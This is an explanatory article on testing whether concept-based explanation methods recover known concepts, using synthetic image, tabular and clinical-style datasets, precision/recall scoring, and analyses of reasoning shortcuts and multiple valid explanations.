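# Testing whether explanation methods recover known concepts, in synthetic and clinical data

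## What a concept explanation is and when the true one is known

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make machine-learning models' predictions understandable to people. It explains predictions using concepts, which are properties of an input that a person can name, such as wheels in a photograph, a bone spur in an x-ray, or a fast heart rate in a patient's chart. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Many tests allow only 0 or 1. An explanation is a set of concepts that together suffice to predict the label, which is whatever the model has to predict.

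Older methods assign importance to raw pieces of the input, such as single pixels. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed under it. When they were shown maps of important pixels, 52% answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. When they were shown scores for the two concepts, nearly everyone answered correctly. The experimenters could mark the answers only because they had trained the classifiers and knew which one relied on the caption. Nobody has that knowledge for most models, and an explanation that people find easy to read may still be wrong.

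### From vital signs to concepts to an alarm

*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) sets up a task like that of a hospital alarm that should fire when at least two of a patient's vital signs are abnormal. The input x is five raw numbers: heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Each of the five concepts, c₁ to c₅, is 1 when its measurement crosses a danger threshold, and the label y is 1 exactly when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ is 2 or more.

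A concept bottleneck model predicts the label in two stages. The first stage turns the input into a probability for each concept, p(c|x), and the second turns the concepts into a probability for the label, p(y|c). The design is called a "bottleneck" because the second stage never receives the raw input. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) brought this design back into wide use.

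Brown and colleagues used logistic regression for both stages. Each stage computes a weighted sum s and converts it to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With made-up weights, the second stage of the alarm could be s = 10(c₁ + … + c₅) − 15. One abnormal sign gives s = −5 and an alarm probability of 0.007; two give s = 5 and a probability of 0.993. If a concept is uncertain after the first stage, the model can average the alarm probability over the concept's possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. For a patient with a definitely fast heart rate, a 60% chance of fever and no other abnormal signs, the alarm probability is 0.6 × 0.993 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 0.60.

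The attraction of this design is that a person can inspect the middle and correct it. A nurse who sees that the thermometer has slipped can set "fever" to 0, and the alarm probability drops to 0.007. (This changes a number inside the model. It does nothing to the patient, and Koh and colleagues stress that such a correction says nothing about what causes what in the world.)

Koh and colleagues trained their models on data with concept labels: ten clinical variables for knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for photographs of birds. They measured task accuracy (for the final label) and concept accuracy separately, and compared several ways of training. The bird model misidentified the species about 24% of the time when its concept stage learned from concept labels alone. Training both stages together, so that the species label could also change the concepts, reduced the error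 to 20%, close to the 17.5% of an ordinary network. That gain is slightly suspicious, because concepts adjusted to help predict the label may drift from what their names mean or carry extra information about the label (leakage).

Many datasets have no concept labels. Concept discovery means trying to find concepts without them. Brown and colleagues, for example, gave their method vital signs and alarms, from which it had to identify "fast heart rate" without a label.

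### Looking for concepts inside a trained model

Bottleneck models, which have concepts by design, are called ante-hoc. Post-hoc methods take an ordinary network already trained to predict labels directly from inputs, and search for concepts in its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each input.

The best-known post-hoc method, TCAV, needs a named concept and examples of it. To look for "fever" in a trained alarm network, a researcher collects charts with and without fever, records one layer's activations for both sets, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the "fever" direction. The TCAV score is the share of alarm cases in which a tiny step along that direction raises the network's alarm score. It counts as evidence only if it differs clearly from the scores obtained with randomly chosen example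 sets.

Post-hoc discovery does not require naming the concept first. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for such methods, describes a procedure in which the researcher fits a second model that rewrites the activations in terms of learned concept dimensions, then gives each dimension a human label and estimates how much it matters to the prediction. The second model is often a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. Kůr and colleagues prove that if the activations can be rebuilt from the concepts with a small error, the error in recovering the network's output from those concepts is at most the rebuilding error times a constant, which measures how sharply the output changes with the activations. The guarantee concerns whether the concepts are sufficient to recover the output, and it holds for any set of directions that rebuilds the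 activations well, including directions that no one could name.

Post-hoc methods also face the problem that the network may not represent the concept at all, which bottleneck models avoid. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read the bird attributes from an ordinary species classifier, they got about 9% of them wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. Conversely, a probe may read a feature that the network does not use, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of how networks pack many features into few units.

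### Three things called ground truth

Researchers need a reference answer, which they call the ground truth, to check any of these methods strictly. They use the term for three quite different references.

The true explanation can be the rule that generated the labels. In the alarm task, the researchers computed the concepts from the measurements and the labels from the concepts, so the correct answer is known. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes a similar set of artificial images, with 16 visual patterns as concepts and six rules that sort the images into three classes. Four of the patterns appear in the images but in none of the rules, so a method that names them as reasons is demonstrably wrong. A good score on such data shows that a method found the concepts that determine the label. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations,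 classifies this as fidelity, provided that the data allow exactly one correct explanation, though they often allow several.

Knowing the rule that generated the data does not establish what a network trained on it does. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the truth about how the data arose from the truth about what the model uses. Suppose that low oxygen and fast breathing always occur together in the training data. A network could then count fast breathing twice, ignore oxygen, and never raise a false alarm. An explanation that lists oxygen would match the rule but misdescribe the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore derive their reference by removing one component of the input and recording how much the model's output changes. The gap between the data's rule and the model's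 behavior is narrower for a bottleneck model, because it makes its prediction from the concepts being tested.

Features planted in activations are another reference. Researchers often do this without a trained network. They choose a set of directions, make each artificial activation by adding up a few of them in random amounts, and run the discovery method on the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in a typical sample. Success shows that a method can separate this sort of mixture. According to the superposition survey, that conclusion applies only to the chosen generator, since nobody knows the true features of a real network or how they are distributed. A failure is probably stronger evidence than a success, because the artificial data are built to satisfy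 the assumption that features are directions that add up.

Labels from human experts are the reference closest to practice. In pathology, a specialist might mark dead tissue or dividing cells on each slide. Agreement with such labels shows that an explanation is plausible to people, but it is weaker evidence of what the model uses, because the model may rely on a coincidence in the data or on a valid sign that the experts did not list.

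The labels can also be poor. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues and most of their successors used. One annotator described each photograph, but the standard training labels give every bird of a species the same attributes. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, so a model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would lose about 18 points of concept accuracy. In medicine, *MedConcept* (2026) reports a similar problem when radiologists' written reports are the reference, because a finding that is visible in the scan but missing from the report counts as the method's mistake.

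### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Testing against known concepts is necessary because a bottleneck model can predict the alarm perfectly, using only its concepts, even when those concepts are wrong.

A model can make no errors and still give an uninformative explanation. If its first stage is flexible, it could learn the single concept "two or more vital signs are abnormal" and copy it to the output. Its explanation would then only restate the rule for when the alarm fires.

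In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of handwritten digits, labeled only by whether their sum was odd or even. The intended concepts are the two digits. But a model that reduces each digit to "odd" or "even" can predict the label just as well, so training on labels alone cannot distinguish this solution from the intended one. They call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. Even with digits restricted to 0 through 4 and the correct final rule supplied, there are 64 reasoning shortcuts. If the model also has to learn the rule, there are about 100,000.

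The models did take shortcuts. Several reached 0.99 on the labels in F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, but none reached 0.5 on the concepts. However, when the label was the sum itself, a task that provably has no shortcuts, a bottleneck model trained without concept labels scored 0.99 on the concepts. In the odd-or-even task, the same type of model scored 0.90 on the labels but 0.09 on the concepts. High label accuracy is good evidence that a model has learned the concepts only if it can't predict the labels accurately without them, which is very hard to establish outside constructed data.

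### Precision, recall and F1

The proposed concepts therefore need their own score. Suppose the true concept is "heart rate above 110" and a method proposes "temperature above 38 °C" instead. Fever and a fast heart rate often occur together, so the proposed concept could easily be mistaken for the true one. Here are ten invented patients.

| Patient | Heart rate | Temperature (°C) | True concept | Proposed concept | Result |
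|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 39.1 | 1 | 1 | true positive |
| 2 | 121 | 38.6 | 1 | 1 | true positive |
| 3 | 117 | 38.4 | 1 | 1 | true positive |
| 4 | 114 | 37.0 | 1 | 0 | false negative |
| 5 | 104 | 38.3 | 0 | 1 | false positive |
| 6 | 96 | 38.8 | 0 | 1 | false positive |
| 7 | 88 | 36.9 | 0 | 0 | true negative |
| 8 | 82 | 37.2 | 0 | 0 | true negative |
| 9 | 75 | 36.6 | 0 | 0 | true negative |
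| 10 | 69 | 37.1 | 0 | 0 | true negative |

Precision is the share of the proposal's 1s that are correct, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the true 1s that the proposal includes, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall cannot make up for poor precision.

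Plain accuracy would give the stand-in a higher score than F1 does, but it would be misleading. The stand-in agrees with the true concept for 7 patients out of 10, while a useless proposal that is 0 for everyone still agrees for 6 out of 10. The useless proposal has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero.

### The steps of a recovery test

A recovery test checks whether a method finds concepts that the researchers already know. It has four steps.

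1. Build the data. The researchers fix the true concepts and the rule that turns them into labels, or plant known directions in artificial activations. They keep the true concept values away from the method under test.
2. Collect proposals. The method receives the inputs and labels, or the activations, and returns M candidates. Each candidate is either a single concept or a whole explanation, such as a set of five concepts for the alarm.
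3. Match the proposals to the truth. Brown and colleagues accept a proposed concept if its F1 score against a true one is at least 0.9 over the whole dataset, so the fever stand-in would fail. In a proposed explanation, every concept must match a different true concept.
4. Count. One possible result is coverage, the share of the true concepts (or of the correct explanations) that turn up among the M proposals. If there is only one correct explanation, the researchers can instead report the minimum M, the number of proposals a person would have to read before reaching it. A method whose first two proposals for the alarm are wrong and whose third contains all five thresholds has a minimum M of 3.

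## Image datasets built from shapes and a known rule

The first step of a recovery test is to build the data, which is easiest with drawings of simple shapes. A program picks a random list of shapes, computes the label from that list with a fixed rule, and draws the picture.

Without a rule that assigns labels, a dataset of shapes can't test whether an explanation method finds the reasons for a prediction. dSprites, one of the image sets covered in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), shows a single shape in 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 1,024 positions, but has no label to explain. It can still test whether a method separates size from rotation.

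Researchers can also delete one part of a drawn image and redraw the rest, which is hard to do cleanly with a photograph. FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose species depends on parts such as beaks and wings, uses this approach. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues based their removal test on FunnyBirds and extended the procedure to tables and time series.

### Fifteen shapes, five of which matter

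*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of this kind. A program includes each of 15 shapes in an image with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It scatters the shapes without overlap and gives each a random color from a list of seven. Color doesn't affect the labels, so a method that groups pieces of the images by color will find the wrong concepts.

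Every image has 15 yes-or-no labels. If zⱼ is 1 when shape j is present, all 15 rules use only z₁ to z₅, and the other ten shapes are distractors. Some of the rules are:

- y₉ = z₃
- y₅ = z₂ or z₅
- y₈ = (z₁ and z₅) or z₂
- y₄ = z₂ XOR z₃
- y₁₀ = (z₁ and z₂) XOR z₄

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Five of the 15 rules use it, and it can mislead methods that judge concepts one at a time. For example, label y₄ is true in half of the images that contain shape 2 and in half of those that don't, so shape 2 looks irrelevant unless shape 3 is also considered.

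In other respects, the labels leave far less doubt about which shapes matter than a single yes-or-no label would. Label y₉ directly indicates shape 3, and y₄ and y₉ together determine shape 2. Under the full set of rules, the labels determine shapes 2 to 5 in every image and shape 1 in seven images out of eight.

Yeh and colleagues compared several methods for finding concepts as directions in a trained network's activations. ACE clusters pieces of the images and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. A variant cuts the images along visible edges into "superpixels". K-means also forms clusters but doesn't rank them, and PCA takes the directions along which the activations vary most. The new method trains its directions so that the network's predictions can be rebuilt from them (the "completeness" criterion) and so that the image pieces closest to each direction resemble one another. Every method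 returned five directions, the true number of relevant shapes, which would be unknown with real data.

Twenty graduate students judged the results. For each direction, a student looked at the ten closest image pieces and chose which of the 15 shapes the pieces most clearly had in common. Each student judged two methods, and each method had eight judges.

| Method | Correct shapes, out of 5 | Answers matching the most common answer, out of 5 | Alignment score |
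|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE with superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | not computed |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

Every method did better than chance, since five random guesses would name about 1.5 of the relevant shapes on average. All eight judges of the new method identified all five shapes.

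High values in the agreement column do not mean that a method found all the relevant shapes. Judges of ACE mostly agreed with one another but found only three of the five shapes. People can agree on what a concept shows even when it repeats another concept or is unrelated to the labels. ACE returned the same shape twice, and one k-means direction was unrelated to the relevant shapes. One PCA direction had a different fault, with two shapes in all ten of its pieces.

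### The alignment score

The last column comes from an automatic score that needs no judges. To test whether direction c detects shape v, the researchers compute the dot product of c with the activations of each image piece, x₁ to x_T. They take the largest value in the image and predict "present" if it exceeds a threshold e. The match is the share of images in which that prediction is right:

Match(c, v) = share of images in which [maxₜ c·xₜ > e] = z_v

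The alignment score takes the best-matching direction for each of the five relevant shapes and averages the results:

Alignment = ⅕ × Σⱼ maxₖ Match(cₖ, j), for j = 1 to 5

Chance is a score of about 0.5, because each shape is in half of the images and a detector that always outputs "absent" is right half the time. ACE's score of 0.741 is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect.

The formula also lets one direction count for several shapes. Suppose a direction responds to shape 1 and shape 2 in the same way. It is wrong about shape 1 only when shape 2 appears without shape 1, which happens in a quarter of the images. The same holds for shape 2, so the direction scores 0.75 for each. The match rule of Brown and colleagues would reject this direction, whose F1 score is 0.8 for either shape. Even if accepted, the direction would count for only one shape.

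Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, regenerated the shape data, with 18,000 training images and 2,000 test images, to test BotCL. This bottleneck model discovers its own concepts and marks where in the image it detects each one. The researchers could therefore apply a stricter check by seeing whether the marked area overlaps one relevant shape or several.

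With 15 concepts, BotCL predicted the labels with 99.8% accuracy, but many of its concepts mixed shapes. It scored 0.744 on purity, which measures whether each concept covers only one shape. The k-means concepts scored 0.978 on purity but predicted the labels with only 74.7% accuracy. When Wang and colleagues limited BotCL to five concepts, the true number, its purity fell to 0.453 and its accuracy to 83.5%, so the method evidently needed extra concepts. The researchers also caution that different sets of concepts can represent the same images equally well, which makes any single reference list an incomplete standard.

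### Shapes that imitate skin lesions

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, wanted images that were harder to take apart. Their Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB) imitates the diagnosis of skin lesions. A large geometric shape on a black background plays the lesion, and smaller shapes inside it play the signs that a dermatologist looks for. The small shapes are semi-transparent and can overlap, as signs on real skin do. An image belongs to one of two classes:

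- Class 1: hexagon and star; or ellipse and star; or triangle, ellipse and "starmarker".
- Class 2: pentagon and tripod; or star and tripod; or rectangle, star and "starmarker".

Two further markers, a cross and a line, appear at random and never affect the class. More random shapes lie outside the lesion.

The program also adds extra markers inside the lesion, provided that they don't contradict the class. This creates a dependence between markers that isn't stated in the rules. An image with a hexagon and a star cannot also contain a tripod, because a star and a tripod would put it in class 2. A network could therefore use a tripod as strong evidence for class 2 without detecting the star. An explanation that included only the tripod would then describe the network accurately, even though the rule also requires a star.

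SCDB has 7,500 images for classification and 6,000 for training concept detectors. Each marker comes with a mask, the smallest circle that encloses it. Lucieri and colleagues used the masks to check where networks detect a concept. For each concept, they fitted a linear classifier to a network's activations. They then covered one patch of the image at a time and mapped where this changed the concept's score. In the best of three networks, the maps included an average of 68% of a marker's circle, and over 80% for most of the markers that matter to the class.

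Lucieri and colleagues concluded that more complex networks represent the concepts better, because those networks' maps located the markers better. But the concept classifiers' accuracy suggests the opposite, since it was 85.7% for the simplest network and 72.8% for the most complex. This conflict is visible because the concepts were known. When the researchers applied the method to photographs of faces, which had no masks, they could only inspect the maps by eye.

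*E-TCAV* (2026), which develops a faster form of TCAV, uses SCDB for its varied concepts and masks. A similar dataset, SynthDerm, from *DISSECT* (2021), varies skin tone, surgical markings and the shape, size and position of the lesion.

### Generators with adjustable settings

Each of these datasets has one fixed design, but newer generators let researchers change one property at a time and see how each change affects the result.

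*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) presents ConceptShapes, image datasets in which the strength of the relationship between concepts and classes can be adjusted. Each image contains two shapes, and the pair determines the class, such as "triangle-rectangle". There are 10, 15 or 21 classes, depending on the number of shapes used. The concepts are five or nine other properties, such as large size, thick outlines or a striped background. Each class has a typical combination of these properties, and each property in an image matches that combination with probability s. At s = 0.5 the concepts carry no information about the class, and at s = 1 the class determines them completely. Opsahl and Antun mostly used s = 0.98, at which about 83% of images with nine concepts match their class's combination in full.

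This is a good way to study models that learn from concept labels. It is less suitable for a recovery test, because the pair of shapes determines the class, and the shapes are not on the list of concepts.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents the most flexible of these generators. One generator draws fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Seven body features have two versions each, hands have six and feet have ten, which gives 2⁷ × 6 × 10 = 7,680 robots. Researchers can choose the rule that determines the type, how common and how visible each feature is, and whether the method receives pictures, text or a table.

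The main experiments use this rule:

score = 6 × (how many of these five the robot has: closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears) + 8 if the feet are pointy − 3 if it has knees − 2 if it has elbows − 16.5

The probability that a robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round head, pointy feet and knees, but none of the other features, has a score of 12 + 8 − 3 − 16.5 = 0.5, so it is a Glorp with probability 0.89. Without the knees, it would almost certainly be a Glorp. With elbows as well as knees, its score would be −1.5, and it would almost certainly be a Drent.

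### Oracle and discovered concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues used the robots to study what happens when people list the concepts after looking at a limited sample. The robots have five kinds of pointy feet and five kinds of flat feet. For feet, the rule depends only on whether they are pointy or flat. The training sample contained six of the ten kinds. One bottleneck model learned seven "oracle" concepts taken from the rule, including "pointy feet". Another learned 12 "discovered" concepts, which replaced "pointy feet" with a separate concept for each of the six kinds of foot in the sample.

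The ten kinds of feet were equally common among the test robots. The researchers measured accuracy before and after replacing the models' concept predictions with the true values, using only robots where a correction had a reasonable chance of changing the result.

| Model | Before corrections | After correcting every concept | Familiar feet, corrected | Unseen feet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
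| Bottleneck, 7 oracle concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% | 93% | 91% |
| Bottleneck, 12 discovered concepts | 77.6% | 85.7% | 92% | 77% |
| Ordinary network | 88% | – | – | – |

With oracle concepts, the bottleneck model outperformed the ordinary network after corrections, but with discovered concepts it still did worse even after every correction. The shortfall comes entirely from the 40% of test robots whose feet were not in the training sample. All six foot concepts are correctly 0 for these robots, so there is nothing to correct, and the model cannot represent that the feet are pointy.

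The rule shows that little of this shortfall is due to the model itself. The seven oracle concepts leave out elbows, which affect the type, so a model that knew all seven perfectly could be right about 93% of the time at best. If it also did not know the shape of the feet, its maximum would be about 77%. The model with discovered concepts reached that accuracy on unseen feet, so it did about as well as its concepts allowed. On real data, nobody could work out this maximum, and the shortfall might look like a weakness of bottleneck models in general.

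Average concept accuracy can also mislead, as it did with the robot images. These are only 32 pixels wide, and the concept detectors could not detect knees at all. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a language model, which was given larger images, with those from a simulated expert. Both were right about 80% of the time. But across the oracle and discovered concepts together, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved 11%. This was because the language model was guessing on knees, the concept that most often needed correction. With oracle concepts alone, the language model's corrections made the bottleneck model slightly less accurate.

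### Sudoku boards

The same benchmark also includes the task of checking whether completed Sudoku boards of handwritten digits are valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is 1 if that group contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 are 1. The program makes invalid boards by corrupting valid ones, for example by swapping entries, and then recomputes the concepts.

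When a rule requires many conditions to hold at once, small errors in detecting each one add up. If each of 27 detectors is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of misjudging a valid board is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar effect when they reduced the images from 50 pixels per cell to 10. Each detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

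Another test measured the share of boards a model could decide with 99% accuracy if it passed the rest to a person. At the higher resolution, a standard bottleneck model decided 80% of the boards and an ordinary network 3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the bottleneck model's design already groups the digits by row, column and block, whereas the ordinary network has to learn that these groups matter.

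### What makes a test easy or hard

Concepts are easier to recover when they are independent, because a wrong concept then rarely resembles the right one. Suppose that two shapes each appear in half of the images. If they are independent, proposing one in place of the other gives an F1 score of 0.5. If both are present or both absent in 95% of the images, the score is 0.95, and the wrong shape passes a threshold of 0.9. Clinical signs often occur together, so success with independent shapes probably overstates how well a method would do on patients. In *Concept frustration* (2026), which generates numbers rather than images, the researchers choose whether the concepts withheld from a model are independent of the known ones, aligned with them or opposed to them.

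The meaning of a score depends on how common the concept is. If each shape in Yeh and colleagues' data appeared in 10% of images instead of half, a detector that always output "absent" would score 0.9 on their match measure. Class labels can also be unbalanced. Under a second robot rule, which uses only the mouth, feet and knees, 87.5% of robots are Glorps, so a model can reach that accuracy by always answering "Glorp".

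Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide the true concepts. If the reference concept is "pointy feet", a proposed concept of "pointy four-sided feet" is always right when it outputs 1, but it misses the other pointy kinds. Its F1 score therefore depends on what share of the pointy feet are four-sided. The score is 0.75 in the robots' training sample, where the share is 60%, and 0.33 among the test robots, where it is 20%.

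Without distractors, a method could pass by listing everything in the image. With 15 shapes, there are 3,003 ways to choose five, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Distractors help only if they are unrelated to the label. The images in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* include irrelevant patterns, but all the patterns sit on tiled backgrounds, and the evaluation does not rule out a network using the background as a shortcut.

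The form of the rule determines which mistakes a test can expose. Methods that score concepts separately fail on XOR, and the Sudoku rule penalizes small detection errors. The rules in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations* also depend on which patterns are absent. Each rule requires one pattern from each of two pairs and forbids four others. The paper's method is given the six rules in advance and only has to choose the one that applies to an image. Two versions of the same network both predicted the class with over 94% accuracy, but the method chose the right rule for 93.7% of images with one version and 54.0% with the other, whose concept predictions were much worse.

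A rule can also have more than one correct explanation, even when its author wrote down only one. If all nine rows of a Sudoku board are valid, each digit appears nine times on the board. If eight columns are also valid, the ninth must be too, so a list of 26 concepts that leaves out any one column predicts the label as accurately as the full list of 27. A test that accepted only the full list would mark the shorter one as wrong. In Sudoku this is a side effect of the rules, whereas Brown and colleagues built their hexagon data to have several correct explanations.

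## Why the same data can have several correct explanations

Brown and colleagues designed the hexagon data to test whether a method can find all the correct explanations of the same labels.

The data are 1,200 points on a flat surface, in six clusters of 200, one at each corner of a hexagon. Each point belongs to one of two classes. A concept here is a straight line, with the value 1 for points on one side and 0 for points on the other. According to the paper, 15 lines separate the clusters, a model needs at least three of them to classify the points, and seven combinations of lines work.

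### Counting the hexagon's explanations

Simple geometry confirms the 15 lines but not the seven combinations. The six clusters form a hexagon, with a gap between each cluster and the next. A line that separates some clusters from the rest passes through two of the six gaps, and there are 15 ways to choose two gaps out of six. Six of the lines separate one cluster from the rest, six separate a pair of neighbors, and three divide the clusters into two groups of three.

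Three lines are necessary only if the two classes alternate around the hexagon. In any other arrangement, the class changes at four gaps or fewer, and two lines are enough. So let clusters 1, 3 and 5 be class 1, and clusters 2, 4 and 6 be class 0. Each gap needs a line through it, because otherwise the clusters on either side would have identical concept values but different classes. Each line passes through two gaps, so with three lines and six gaps, each gap gets exactly one line. There are 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 ways to pair the six gaps, which gives 15 candidate triples of lines.

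All 15 work if the final step can be any rule. Moving from one cluster to the next crosses exactly one line and therefore changes exactly one concept. The number of concepts with the value 1 then alternates between odd and even, as the class does, so the model can determine the class by checking whether that number is odd or even.

Brown and colleagues' final step, logistic regression, is less flexible. It compares a weighted sum of the concepts with a cutoff, which works for only six of the triples when every concept is exactly 0 or 1.

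| What the three lines cut off | Number of triples | Does a weighted sum work? |
|---|---|---|
| Three alternate clusters, one each | 2 | Yes |
| Half of the hexagon, and the middle cluster of each half | 3 | Yes |
| Half of the hexagon, in three different ways | 1 | Yes |
| One cluster, and two pairs that share the opposite cluster | 6 | No |
| Half of the hexagon, and the two pairs that the halving line splits | 3 | No |

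For an example from the second row, suppose h is 1 only for clusters 1, 2 and 3, a is 1 only for cluster 2, and b is 1 only for cluster 5. Then h − a + b is 1 for odd clusters and 0 for even ones.

In one example from the fourth row, one line cuts off cluster 1, a second cuts off clusters 3 and 4, and a third cuts off clusters 4 and 5. The concept for cluster 1 is 0 in clusters 2 to 5, so only the two pair concepts distinguish them. Their values are (0, 0) in cluster 2, (1, 0) in cluster 3, (1, 1) in cluster 4 and (0, 1) in cluster 5. For any weights, the weighted sums for clusters 3 and 5 add up to the same total as those for clusters 2 and 4. Clusters 3 and 5 therefore can't both be above the cutoff while 2 and 4 are both below it. The same argument rules out the last row.

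The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the total as seven in one place and "more than 7" in another, and it reports that any given concept belongs to two valid explanations. If every concept in use belonged to exactly two, the total number of memberships would be even, but seven explanations of three concepts each make 21. The count of six is consistent with two explanations per concept, because those six triples use nine of the lines exactly twice each and never use the six lines that cut off a pair.

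The difference may arise because the concepts in these models are probabilities rather than exact 0s and 1s. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez report in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a final step trained on such probabilities predicts labels better than one trained on the true concepts. Probabilities of 0.7 for one cluster and 0.99 for its neighbor distinguish the two clusters, even though the concept counts as present in both. With that information, a weighted sum can work for some of the excluded triples. But if the hexagon is regular, rotating a triple that works gives another that works, so the extra triples would come in threes or sixes. The total could then be nine or 12, but not seven.

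The best methods found six of the supposed seven explanations, which would be a perfect score if there are only six.

The number of correct explanations therefore depends on the data, the models allowed, and how many concepts an explanation may contain. For example, adding any of the other 12 lines to one of the six triples gives a set that still predicts every class, so there are at least 72 explanations with four lines. Researchers have to decide which models and how many concepts to allow before they can list the correct explanations.

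### When labels do not fix what a concept means

Each line in the hexagon data describes a real property of the points, and different explanations use different properties. Labels can also leave the meaning of a single concept ambiguous, which makes reasoning shortcuts possible, such as reading digits only as "odd" or "even".

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give a very small example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. An image shows two bits, each 0 or 1, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ. The model converts the image into two concepts and then applies XOR to them. The rule is fixed and correct, and the training data include all four combinations of bits.

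The model's concept stage is a table that assigns one of four outputs to each of the four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables. The label stays correct if 00 and 11 each become either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each become either 01 or 10. That leaves two options for each combination, or 2⁴ = 16 tables. One is the intended reading and the other 15 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, 00 and 11 both become 00, while 01 and 10 both become 01. The first concept is then always 0, and the second always equals the label.

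Three of the 15 shortcuts lose no information, because they only swap the two bits, negate both, or do both. Bortolotti and colleagues count such differences as harmless. Their definition of "intended semantics" lets learned concepts differ from the true ones in order and by any reversible recoding, such as negation, as long as the final step compensates. Brown and colleagues' match rule also accepts a concept's negation. The other 12 shortcuts merge combinations that should stay separate, and no later step can undo that.

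The number of possible tables falls sharply if the model has to read each concept from its own bit. Each reader can then copy the bit, negate it, always output 0 or always output 1. Only two of the 16 pairs of readers preserve the label, the pair in which both copy and the pair in which both negate.

The same counting method works for any task with a known rule. The number of shortcuts is the number of tables that give the correct label for every combination in the training data, minus one for the intended table. If m combinations share a label, a table can map each of them to any of the m, which multiplies the count by mᵐ. In the hospital alarm, which uses five vital signs, six combinations leave the alarm silent and 26 trigger it, so there are 6⁶ × 26²⁶ tables, or about 3 × 10⁴¹. Brown and colleagues' models can represent almost none of them, because each concept has to be a threshold on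 a weighted sum of the measurements. A more flexible concept stage would not rule them out this way.

Models often learn shortcuts when they exist. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) used three bits and a label showing whether the number of 1s was odd, which is also the rule that makes all 15 hexagon triples work. They gave the models the three true bits as input, so the models only had to copy them. For each of three ways of combining a neural network with logical rules, they trained models until 30 of them predicted the labels almost perfectly. All 90 had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made each concept depend only on its own bit, none of the models learned one.

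They found similar results when the models had to add two handwritten digits. Between 83% and 100% of models learned shortcuts when a concept could depend on both digits, and none did when each digit had its own concept. Bortolotti and colleagues can treat addition as a task without shortcuts only because all their models read the digits separately.

In these experiments the training data contained every combination of concepts, so more data would not have helped. Gaps in the data add more shortcuts. In another of the 2023 experiments, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and each pair was either all even or all odd. A model could then read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right, because 4 + 8 and 3 + 9, for example, both make 12. Even when the models read each digit separately, their F1 scores were between 0.85 and 0.99 on the labels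 but below 0.01 on the concepts.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If the rules connect some concepts only with one another, a model can exchange values within that group without affecting anything else. Arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, allows similar shortcuts. If the labels depend only on the difference between two clock times, moving both forward by an hour doesn't change the labels.

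### Looking for concepts without labels

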